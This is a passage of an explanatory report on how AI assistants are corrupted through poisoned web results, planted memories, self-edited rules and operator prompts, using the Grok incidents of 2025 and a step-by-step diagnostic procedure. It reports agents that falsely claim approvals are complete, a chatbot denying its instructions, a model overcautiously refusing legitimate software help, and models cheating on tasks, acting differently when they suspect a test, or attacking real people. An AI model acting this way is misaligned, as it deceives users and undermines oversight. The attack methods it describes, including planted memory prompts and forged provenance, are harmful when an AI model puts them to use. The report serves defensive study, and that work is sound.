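To find the network, the researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients and kept those that seemed to coordinate their posts. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three publishing platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to them. Many accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on the video platform Bilibili the median account had nine followers.

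The researchers then asked nine assistants nine shopping questions. The network's accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that could be retrieved. Counting every page that named the relevant client raises the share to 20%, but this includes some genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin relied on the network most. In two of three runs, it described bicycle makers as "one king and four queens" and named as king a client that the network had promoted in 1,185 articles.

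These figures measure how far the articles reached, but not how much they changed the answers. In a second set of questions, assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68%. The assistants did not name a client more often when the network had published more about it. Some of the articles may also be accurate. An advertisement disguised as independent advice misleads readers about who wrote it, but it is retrieval contamination only if it also contains a false claim.

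### Weighing sources and checking their independence

An assistant can ignore pages that anyone can edit or give them less weight. Zhang and colleagues tried blocking eight sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, which prevents their attack from using those sites. An automated quality score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that this score barely reflects the loss of first-hand advice. They may be right, but their measurements don't show a serious loss of quality. Blocking these sites also doesn't stop false claims on ordinary websites.

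Filtering out strange-looking text is less promising. The planted passages read more smoothly than genuine comments, so a filter for awkward text would tend to remove the genuine comments instead. An article's form is also easy to change. After the March 2026 broadcast, the network that Tang and colleagues studied published fewer ranked lists and more articles framed as a buyer's question.

Requiring several sources to agree sounds safer, but it fails if one person wrote them all. Suppose each of three pages has a 10% chance of making a false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

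0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If the same person wrote all three, the chance is still about one in ten. The results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that it gave such pages credit for agreeing without checking whether they had a common origin.

Coordinated publishing leaves traces. Accounts in the Chinese network used the same title templates, promoted the same client in the same weeks and copied articles to other platforms, often within an hour. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants not treat pages from such a group as independent evidence, and that they consider the account's history as well as the site's reputation. They did not test how much this would improve the answers. A single article rarely reveals the connection, so the assistant would need information about other articles and accounts.

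### Thin evidence, citations and removal

When one obscure page is the only source, the best answer may be that there isn't enough reliable information, but assistants seldom say so. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, 73% of the answers that used planted content gave no warning. Chen and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to examine sources and cross-check claims. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash.

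Too much caution makes an assistant less useful. Chen and colleagues also asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. With three planted pages, it still refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install an invented add-on in all ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini had almost never failed on the main product-advice questions, so good results there may not carry over to software installation.

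Citations help readers check an answer, but they don't show that the assistant has checked anything. Of the 156 answers in which Guerra and colleagues' pages appeared, 144 cited the page beside the claim. A link can also make a bad source seem more credible. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, 30 answers linked to the Pravda network without using the links to support a false claim, but only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the network as one side in conflicting reports. A useful citation would tell the reader who runs the site and whether any independent source agrees.

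Removing an isolated page from the search index should work well, because pages that search engines had not found never affected an answer in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. Removal is less effective against a network. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but Sadeghi reports that they still repeated Russian disinformation from other unreliable sources. Most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested also reached the Chinese network through copies on other websites, which would remain if a platform deleted the originals.

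Removal also leaves the data void open for the next false claim. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show warnings on subjects with data voids and work with reputable news organisations to fill them. Good information does reach the answers when it exists. When Tang and colleagues asked about a stock-advice firm that the Chinese network promoted, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty. But reliable reporting takes time, and Guerra and colleagues' attack worked best on breaking news. In the first hours after an event, an assistant may have to say that nobody has confirmed a claim yet.

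## What happens when corrupted text is saved in an assistant's memory?

A claim planted on a web page can outlast the page if an assistant saves it as a note. Many assistants now save notes without the user asking.

### How an assistant writes and reads its notes

ChatGPT keeps saved memories, which are details the user asked it to remember or that it picked out as useful. OpenAI stores them separately from conversations, so deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it. ChatGPT can also add details from past conversations to a new one, which OpenAI compares to custom instructions. Claude generates memories by default on Anthropic's individual plans. It uses the same memory for chat and for Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. A corrupted memory from a chat could therefore affect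 Cowork's later work.

In the notation used earlier, the assistant updates its memory m after conversation t from what the user typed (x) and what it looked up (r):

m₍t+1₎ = Write(m₍t₎, x₍t₎, r₍t₎)

Corrupted text saved in memory outlasts the conversation, unlike text in a prompt, but it doesn't change the model's weights as retraining would, and it usually affects only one account. It can also enter an employer's workspace, because OpenAI transfers a user's memories when they merge a personal account into that workspace.

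*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker puts a payment instruction, valid until 30 June, in a supplier's PDF. The agent saves the account details without the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into the obsolete account. Chu points out that this kind of attack is hard to notice because saving the details and reading them later each look normal, and neither conversation contains evidence of both steps.

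Chen and colleagues ran 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The planted rule was in memory afterwards in 84.2% of runs. The agents recalled it in 76.1%, followed it in 53.7% and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. The largest drop was between recalling the rule and following it, as about 71% of the agents that recalled it went on to follow it. The researchers made sure that the planted text reached the agent and gave it a later task likely to bring the note up, so the 50.3% is not the risk to an ordinary user. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found that all were susceptible, but the later effects varied a great deal.

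### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to use assistants' memories for advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it. The prompts Microsoft found asked for a summary of the page but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

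Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained whole sales pitches. The free software package CiteMET provides ready-made buttons, so a company needs little skill to add one. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although it doesn't require changing any training data.

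Microsoft observed attempts to plant notes in assistants' memory, but it gave no figures for how often people clicked the buttons, how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a saved note changed later advice. It said that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is invented.

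OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes beyond the finding. It counts the harm as having happened, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. Its AI-generated summary also misreports 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

Researchers could measure the effect by clicking each button from a new account and checking what the assistant saved. They could then compare the recommendations it gives that account with those it gives an account without the note.

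### Agents that rewrite their own rules

After a task, some agents may edit not only their notes but also their standing instructions, their rules for what to remember, or their skills, which are saved procedures or small programs that they reuse. These edits change s and m in the formula. An edit that helps with one task can cause harm in another, even if nobody is attacking the agent.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated personal assistant that had access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, bank records and medical appointments. The researchers wrote 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five tasks of each sequence, the agent received feedback on its work and could edit one part of itself. The researchers then switched editing off and gave it five safety tests. A second agent with the same model but no edits took the same tests.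 The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

In one sequence, an agent running Kimi K2.5 wrote itself a rule to assume the standard limits whenever a task needed approval. When the user later asked for an email saying that a supplier's paperwork was still pending, the agent stated that the internal approvals were complete.

| | Agents that edited themselves | Twins without edits |
|---|---|---|
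| Completed the task (selected tests) | 47.2% | 35.7% |
| Failed on safety (selected tests) | 43.9% (316 of 720) | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Failed on safety (all versions tried) | 32.2% (1,105 of 3,435) | 24.3% (833 of 3,435) |

The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect. Das and colleagues started with tests that the unedited twin had passed, then reworded them up to five times to find versions that only the self-edited agent would fail. This selection largely explains the zero. The last row is a fairer comparison because it includes every version they tried. It suggests that self-editing raised the failure rate by about a third. These tests were still designed to find failures, so neither rate applies to everyday use.

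Some of the failures are also debatable. One agent had a rule to put full insurance numbers on all benefits paperwork, and it later sent those numbers and bank details to a friend in a message about being late for dinner. The twin withheld the details, which was safer, but the user had asked to include them, so the self-edited agent was following a request as well as its own rule.

On the selected tests, edits to skills led to failures most often (55.8%), followed by edits to standing instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%). One edited tool hid private details only if the agent requested it. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that checked Kimi K2.5's written reasoning for risks. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from edited instructions or memory but only 54.8% of those from edited skills, because a faulty program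 can cause harm while the agent's reasoning looks fine.

### Does an agent drift over a thousand interactions?

Das and colleagues' agents had only five tasks in which to edit themselves, and evidence about much longer use is weak. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in systems that had drifted. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows, and although the longest had 1,847 interactions, half had 127 or fewer. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how quickly a deployed agent changes.

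*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Rath for the claim that biases in an agent's memory gradually pull it away from its original instructions. Rath's simulation gives that claim little support, because workflows with long-term memory were more stable than those without it.

Gradual change is still plausible. If an agent repeatedly summarises its notes, details such as an expiry date can disappear without any single planted entry causing the loss. To measure this, researchers would have to save a real agent's notes at intervals over months and give the agent the same tasks with each version.

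### Asking the user and recording the source

An assistant can ask its user before it saves anything, but the best evidence is about asking later, when an agent is about to act on a note. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six models as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. In one version, the software labelled each note as coming from the user or from outside. In another, it also blocked outside notes from triggering a payment or sending data until the user had seen the note's source and approved it.

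| Model | No safeguard | Labels only | Labels and enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures are the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Labels alone were almost enough for four models but not for Terra or Llama, so an operator that relies only on labels could lose protection by switching models. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who wrongly approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%.

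The rules added exchanges with the user even when there was no attacker. The assistant needed 15 genuine facts from outside documents, and each required one exchange the first time it mattered, which affected 14% of the 105 requests. The software then treated the fact as the user's own statement and did not ask again. With the cautious models, labels without rules were more annoying, because the software merged the user's answers with outside notes on the same subject and labelled the result as untrusted, so the assistant later asked for the same detail again.

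These results probably overstate how well the safeguard works. The planted texts were simple, and the simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas a real user might copy the false account number from the attacker's email. Motwani also assumed that attackers could not put text in the user's own messages. A "Summarize with AI" button does this, so the software would label the button's prompt as trusted unless it treated text from links as outside text.

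Attackers may also forge the record of where a note came from. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own device, planted notes succeeded about 80% of the time when the system kept no record of their origin and never when it did. But up to 30% succeeded when the attacker made them look like the agent's own work. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a stronger record, in which each entry has a cryptographic signature and links to the entries it came from. A signature can reveal that someone has altered a note, but not that the note was false to begin with.

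### Keeping outside text out of memory

An assistant could refuse to save anything it reads in outside documents, but this only works if the rule also covers its own notes about them. Motwani tried a filter that looked for suspicious keywords and a rule that deleted exact copies of outside text after a time. Neither made any difference, because the notes the models had written in their own words remained. A complete ban should stop planted documents from corrupting the assistant's memory, but the assistant would also lose useful facts, such as a supplier's new address.

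Screening for suspicious text is less restrictive but misses plain falsehoods. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false memories to a standard memory test, such as a memory that a user had 15 playlists when they had 20. The false memories made up 1.2% of the collection, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The screening system caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test but blocked none of these false memories. It couldn't detect that 15 was wrong without having the correct number.

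Karunanidhi then tried ranking notes by source as well as by how closely they matched the question. At the original setting, a trusted note could outrank an outside one only if the outside note's lead in similarity was below 0.175. The false notes had gained 0.32 by imitating the wording of the questions, so the ranking had no effect. A stronger penalty for outside notes worked when most of them were irrelevant to the question. But when the correct answers also came from outside, the penalty excluded them too, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests reserving some places for each kind of source instead, but has not tested this.

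### Inspecting, deleting and restoring

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot can view and delete saved memories. This should work well for an obvious entry such as "this shop is the most trusted source" if the user looks, but Microsoft's report gives no evidence of how often people do. ChatGPT's memory summary also doesn't necessarily include every memory, according to a forum reply in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* that cites OpenAI's guidance. Deleting a ChatGPT memory leaves the original conversation in place, so a user who lets ChatGPT refer to past conversations should delete both.

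Leaving the repair to the agent is riskier. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents asked in general terms to clean up their memory removed the planted rule 86.3% of the time, but only 56.1% of the time without also losing good memories they needed to keep. The success rate ranged from 21% to 93% among combinations that used the same memory system, A-MEM, so choosing a good memory system isn't enough.

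A record of sources makes deletion more reliable. When Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item, no planted notes survived in the versions with labels. In the versions without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted notes that the models had saved remained, because nothing connected them to the documents. Motwani did not measure how many good notes the withdrawal removed.

Restoring an earlier state removes a bad entry even if nobody can find it, but it also loses every good note saved since. OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans. Users can reset Claude's memory, but Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* warns that they can't undo this and will have to start from scratch. If an agent edits its own instructions and skills, its operator can keep dated copies of those files and put the old ones back. This should restore the agent's earlier behaviour,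 since the weights have not changed. Das and colleagues did not test a rollback, though; they compared edited agents with unedited twins.

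## What went wrong with Grok in 2025, and how can investigators identify the route?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone on X, the social network xAI also owns, can tag Grok's account in a post and get a short public reply. Grok went badly wrong several times in 2025, and xAI traced three of these failures to instructions from inside the company. In those three cases, the corruption came through the operator's instructions, s in the earlier formula.

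### The replies about "white genocide"

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed the instruction on a colleague who had thought it would help, and that the company removed it.

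On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about organised killings of white farmers, in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, the answer did not mention baseball. In a statement printed in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change got round the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

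The pattern of replies supports this account. People asking about baseball had not provoked Grok, so hostile prompts can't explain its replies to them. Grok also raised the same topic in many unrelated conversations within hours, as one would expect if they all shared an instruction.

Grok's own statements were much less useful. When someone asked whether it had instructions to discuss white genocide, it answered that it did not, eWeek reports. But in February, its reasoning had revealed a real instruction. A chatbot's description of its instructions can therefore give investigators a lead, but they need the actual prompt to confirm it. In mid-May, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

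### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The July incident is harder to explain because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days. The timeline below combines Czopek's account with Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
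| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Holiday weekend | xAI's public prompt now tells Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A software update also brings old, discarded instructions back into use |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | Grok's account begins to disown the posts |
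| 8 July, later | xAI pauses Grok's replies; it also removes the "politically incorrect" line that day |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and blames the old instructions |

The best-known exchange began when an account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". According to Tufekci's *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, the account was a fake designed to cause outrage. Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism. It named Hitler when a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem.

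### What each explanation predicts

xAI said the old instructions had been live for 16 hours. They told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. As a result, Grok copied the views of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. To find these lines, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the bad answers stop. It called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

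According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please its users, then blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Both remarks fit xAI's account. But he also said that the foundation model underneath Grok had taken in "too much garbage", which puts the cause in the training data.

Critics objected that some of the posts were unprompted. The historian Angus Johnston called Musk's and xAI's explanations "easily falsified", and Engadget also reported that Grok had sometimes produced Nazi references without prompting.

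| Explanation | What it predicts | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions (s) | The trouble starts after 11 p.m. on 7 July, is worst in hateful threads and ends when xAI removes the lines | The timing of the worst posts fits; the unprompted posts fit less well |
| The new "politically incorrect" line (s) | Answers change from the weekend onwards, even in ordinary threads | Grok's answers about Hollywood changed after the announcement; xAI removed the line on 8 July |
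| Manipulation by users (x) | Abuse appears only after provocation | The Steinberg account was bait, but some posts were unprompted |
| Bad training data (D) | The tendency exists before July and survives a change of prompt | Such data could have supplied the language, but doesn't explain the sudden change |
| Missing safety training (θ) | The model misbehaves under other prompts too | One anonymous source |

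The anonymous source, who had worked closely with Grok's models, spoke to the technology news site The Information. According to Futurism, this person thought that the underlying model had no Nazi tendencies but that the version on X lacked some controls that developers usually add after pre-training. If so, the weights contributed to the incident even though nobody changed them on 7 July.

Bad training data alone is a weak explanation. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes that it wouldn't explain how Grok became so antisemitic after a single update. Musk elaborated on the explanation in a post of 13 July, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), complaining that the internet contains far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing. But a model that simply absorbed that mixture would not be expected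 to praise Hitler.

The role of the "politically incorrect" line is harder to determine. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that Grok had previously linked claims of Jewish control of Hollywood to antisemitic myths, but when users tested it after Musk's announcement, it suggested that "a particular group" was filling films with propaganda. In another answer, quoted in Ha's *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, Grok named Jewish executives. The old instructions can't have caused any answer Grok gave before they went live on the night of 7 July. But xAI removed both sets of instructions on 8 July, so the improvement afterwards doesn't show which set had caused the antisemitic answers.

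xAI could separate the two by giving Grok the same posts with only the old lines, only the new line, both and neither. It said it had run ablations, but it published no figures.

Most likely, a change of instructions set off the worst posts, the model's training supplied the antisemitic language, and provocation shaped many of the replies. xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" plausibly describes what changed on 7 July, but it is misleading as a full account of the cause, because the same instructions might have made a differently trained model merely rude.

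Some of what critics disliked about Grok was not corruption from xAI's point of view. Zvi's *No, Grok, No* quotes an exchange in which Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Musk had promised a chatbot with less of what he saw as left-wing bias, so xAI may have wanted answers like this, though it did not want Grok to praise Hitler.

### How the incident caused another one

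Grok 4 had its own problem within days. It has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and the line xAI added to the prompt in response. The line said that on questions about Grok's identity, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and instructed Grok to avoid searching in such cases.

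The old instructions had caused the original posts, but the surname answers came through retrieval (r). Removing those instructions could not fix the surname answers, because the meme was still online. xAI could hardly delete every copy of the meme, so it used the system prompt to keep Grok from using them. Bing Chat had shown a similar weakness in 2023, when it searched for a user and found his posts about the chatbot.

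Someone who saw only the word "MechaHitler" from Grok could easily have concluded that xAI's repair had failed. An investigator would have to ask Grok its surname with search switched off to tell the two faults apart.

### A procedure for finding the route

To identify the route, investigators can change one part of the system at a time and see whether the bad behaviour continues. It makes sense to start with the parts that are quick to change and leave the training data until last.

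Investigators should copy the evidence before changing anything, as CoSAI's incident guide advises. The full text that reached the model is especially useful, because it may differ from the official prompt. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, but people reading them could not have known that a software update would bring back old instructions in July.

Investigators should also check that the usual system produced the answer. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that software may have sent the request to a weaker model, or a silent update may have changed the model's behaviour. A busy system may also shorten the context or switch off a checking step to save computing power. Such a fault might appear only at peak hours, so a test at midnight would miss it.

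| Step | If the behaviour continues | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the input in a fresh session | Earlier messages in the conversation are not necessary | Suspect the conversation (x) |
| 2. Clear the memory, or use a new account | Saved notes are not necessary | Suspect memory (m) |
| 3. Switch off search, document retrieval and other tools | Retrieved text is not necessary, which rules out retrieval contamination and injection through those sources | Suspect retrieved text (r) |
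| 4. Restore the old system prompt | The recent change of instructions is not necessary | Suspect the operator's instructions (s) |
| 5. Run the bare model, without a system prompt, memory or tools | The weights can produce the behaviour from this input alone | Suspect the context or the surrounding software |
| 6. Give the same input to an earlier checkpoint | The cause is probably older than that checkpoint, or lies in the input itself | Suspect training since then: online learning, fine-tuning or poisoned data |
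| 7. Examine the training data | Look further back, or reconsider the earlier steps | Retraining without the suspect data confirms the cause |

After each step, investigators should put the part back before they test the next one. Otherwise they may remove two things, as xAI did on 8 July, and not know which one mattered. Once they suspect a particular part, they can also add it to a system that is working properly. If adding a saved note to a new account produces the same bad answers, that note is much more likely to be the cause.

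Step 1 keeps the user's original message, so it can't rule out a hostile prompt in that message. Investigators can check for one by making the same request in several ordinary ways. If only the original wording produces the bad behavior, it may be a jailbreak or contain a trigger. Investigators should also remove any attached file, because starting a fresh session wouldn't remove an instruction hidden there.

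The bare model may swear or reveal dangerous information simply because it no longer has the instructions that normally prevent this, so investigators need to check whether it does so more often than the earlier checkpoint under the same conditions. If it does, records of who trained the model between the two versions can help distinguish online learning from third-party fine-tuning. Investigators can also use these records to identify which data to search, which is far easier than starting with all of the model's training data.

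### A worked case

Suppose a travel insurer gives its customers 60 days to make a claim. In early March its AI assistant starts telling people they have 14. The company that supplies the model had released an update on 1 March. On 2 March the insurer added an instruction to the system prompt to prefer sources that answer the question directly. Both changes are obvious possible causes of the error.

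The investigators save the evidence and ask the assistant a customer's question 200 times in fresh sessions. It gives the wrong deadline 57 times. It gives the wrong deadline 60 times when they use a new account with no memory, so the error can occur without the earlier conversation or saved notes.

They then switch off search, and the wrong deadline disappears. This result is not conclusive, because the assistant now mostly answers that it doesn't know. In the logs, many of the wrong answers follow a visit to the website of a firm that charges for help with late claims. The site gives the deadline as 14 days. When the investigators block that page but leave search on, the assistant gives the right deadline all 200 times.

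The page is a year old, though, so it doesn't explain why the complaints began in March. The investigators therefore test the page and the prompt in every combination:

| | Page available | Page blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2 wrong answers out of 200 | 0 out of 200 |
| New prompt | 60 out of 200 | 0 out of 200 |

Finally, they ask the model's provider for access to the version from before 1 March. With the new prompt and the page available, the older version gives 55 wrong answers, so the model update did not cause them. They have no reason to examine the training data.

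The errors came from retrieval contamination, and the new instruction made them common instead of rare. The insurer should both block the page and rewrite the instruction. Restoring the old prompt alone would still leave about one answer in 100 wrong, and if the insurer only blocked the page, the assistant would still be prone to repeating errors from similar pages.

Even a result of zero errors leaves some doubt, because a system with a 1.5% error rate would produce no errors in 200 tests about one time in 20.

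### When is a difference between two versions real?

The difference between 2 wrong answers and 60 is obvious, but many changes are much smaller. These are harder to detect because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and so do the scores a judge gives them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure how large a change must be for a test to detect it reliably.

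Kaplan gives the example of a fine-tuned model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, but with 1,000 answers from each version this means only 4 bad answers against 9. If both versions really had a rate of 0.65%, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

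n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here that comes to about 4,000 answers. This number assumes the answers are independent, but answers to different wordings of the same question are not. In Kaplan's data, this dependence multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the requirement to as many as 12,000 answers.

To measure the noise directly, Kaplan used a null test, in which the same model answers the same questions twice, so any difference must be due to chance. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needed, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Two of the 40 model versions showed a difference that looked statistically significant, which is the number chance alone would produce.

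With 30 such questions in six wordings each, the test could detect a change of about 3 points in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, when it reasoned before answering. In comparisons without reasoning, the answers varied more, so the test could only detect changes of at least 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the models and little from the judge, so a better judge would hardly help. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

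Kaplan also found a more surprising problem when he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that included subtly harmful answers. He varied the share of harmful answers and measured how much less often the model gave the aligned answer to the self-interest questions than a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
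| Change with reasoning on (percentage points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Change with reasoning off (percentage points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model looked healthy as long as it reasoned first. About 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, were enough to hide most of the change. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it was not hiding bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answered directly.

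Damage hidden by a model's reasoning could badly mislead an investigator. Suppose an operator shortens the reasoning in June to save money, and bad answers appear the same day. Restoring the setting stops them, so it looks like the cause, but the damage may have come from fine-tuning in March. Investigators should run both the bare model and the earlier checkpoint with reasoning on and off. Kaplan's results come from two small models, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in larger ones.

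Reading a model's internal activity avoids this problem, but it can show that a model has changed without showing that it has become worse. Kaplan's internal measure of power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, even when the answers looked normal. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the measure about twice as far as adding harmful advice then did.

### Hidden triggers and closed systems

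The procedure can miss a backdoor if the tests never include its trigger. If the trigger is a phrase in the new system prompt, restoring the old prompt also stops the bad behaviour, and the operator wrongly blames the prompt's wording. Testing the new prompt on an earlier checkpoint would help, because a model without the backdoor should not react to the phrase.

Outsiders can do only part of the procedure. A user can open a fresh session, clear the memory and perhaps switch off search. If the operator publishes its prompts, a researcher can try them on a model available through a developer interface, but the provider may have changed that model. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

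The later steps need the company's cooperation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI published its prompts but disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Outsiders could therefore examine the prompts but could not test Musk's claim about garbage in the foundation model. Similarly, the cause of Tay's behavior is still disputed because Microsoft never published the logs.

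### Models that suspect a test

The procedure assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it did with the original user, but this assumption is becoming less safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

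A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's audit found that in 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on test awareness in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task that offered an easy way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on one task. Kaplan found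 no sign that test awareness had affected his measurements, but his models were much smaller.

AISI ran into this difficulty when it investigated an incident from one of its own cyber security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test's task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that bad behaviour in a simulation is still important evidence, even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

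Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving well only for the test. Investigators can check for this at the start by replaying a large sample of real conversations without changing anything. If users received bad answers 5% of the time and the replay produces them 0.5% of the time, something about the replay is affecting the model. Until investigators find the cause, they can conclude very little when a bad answer disappears after they clear the memory or restore the prompt.

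## Which safeguards work against which route?

Safeguards can keep corruption out (prevention), reveal it (detection), limit the harm while it lasts (containment) or return the system to normal (recovery). The table gives a leading safeguard of each kind for every route, with the strongest type of evidence for it. "Deployment" means a company used the safeguard with real users and it appears to have helped. "Experiments" means only tests support it, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning.

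| Route | Prevention | Detection | Containment | Recovery |
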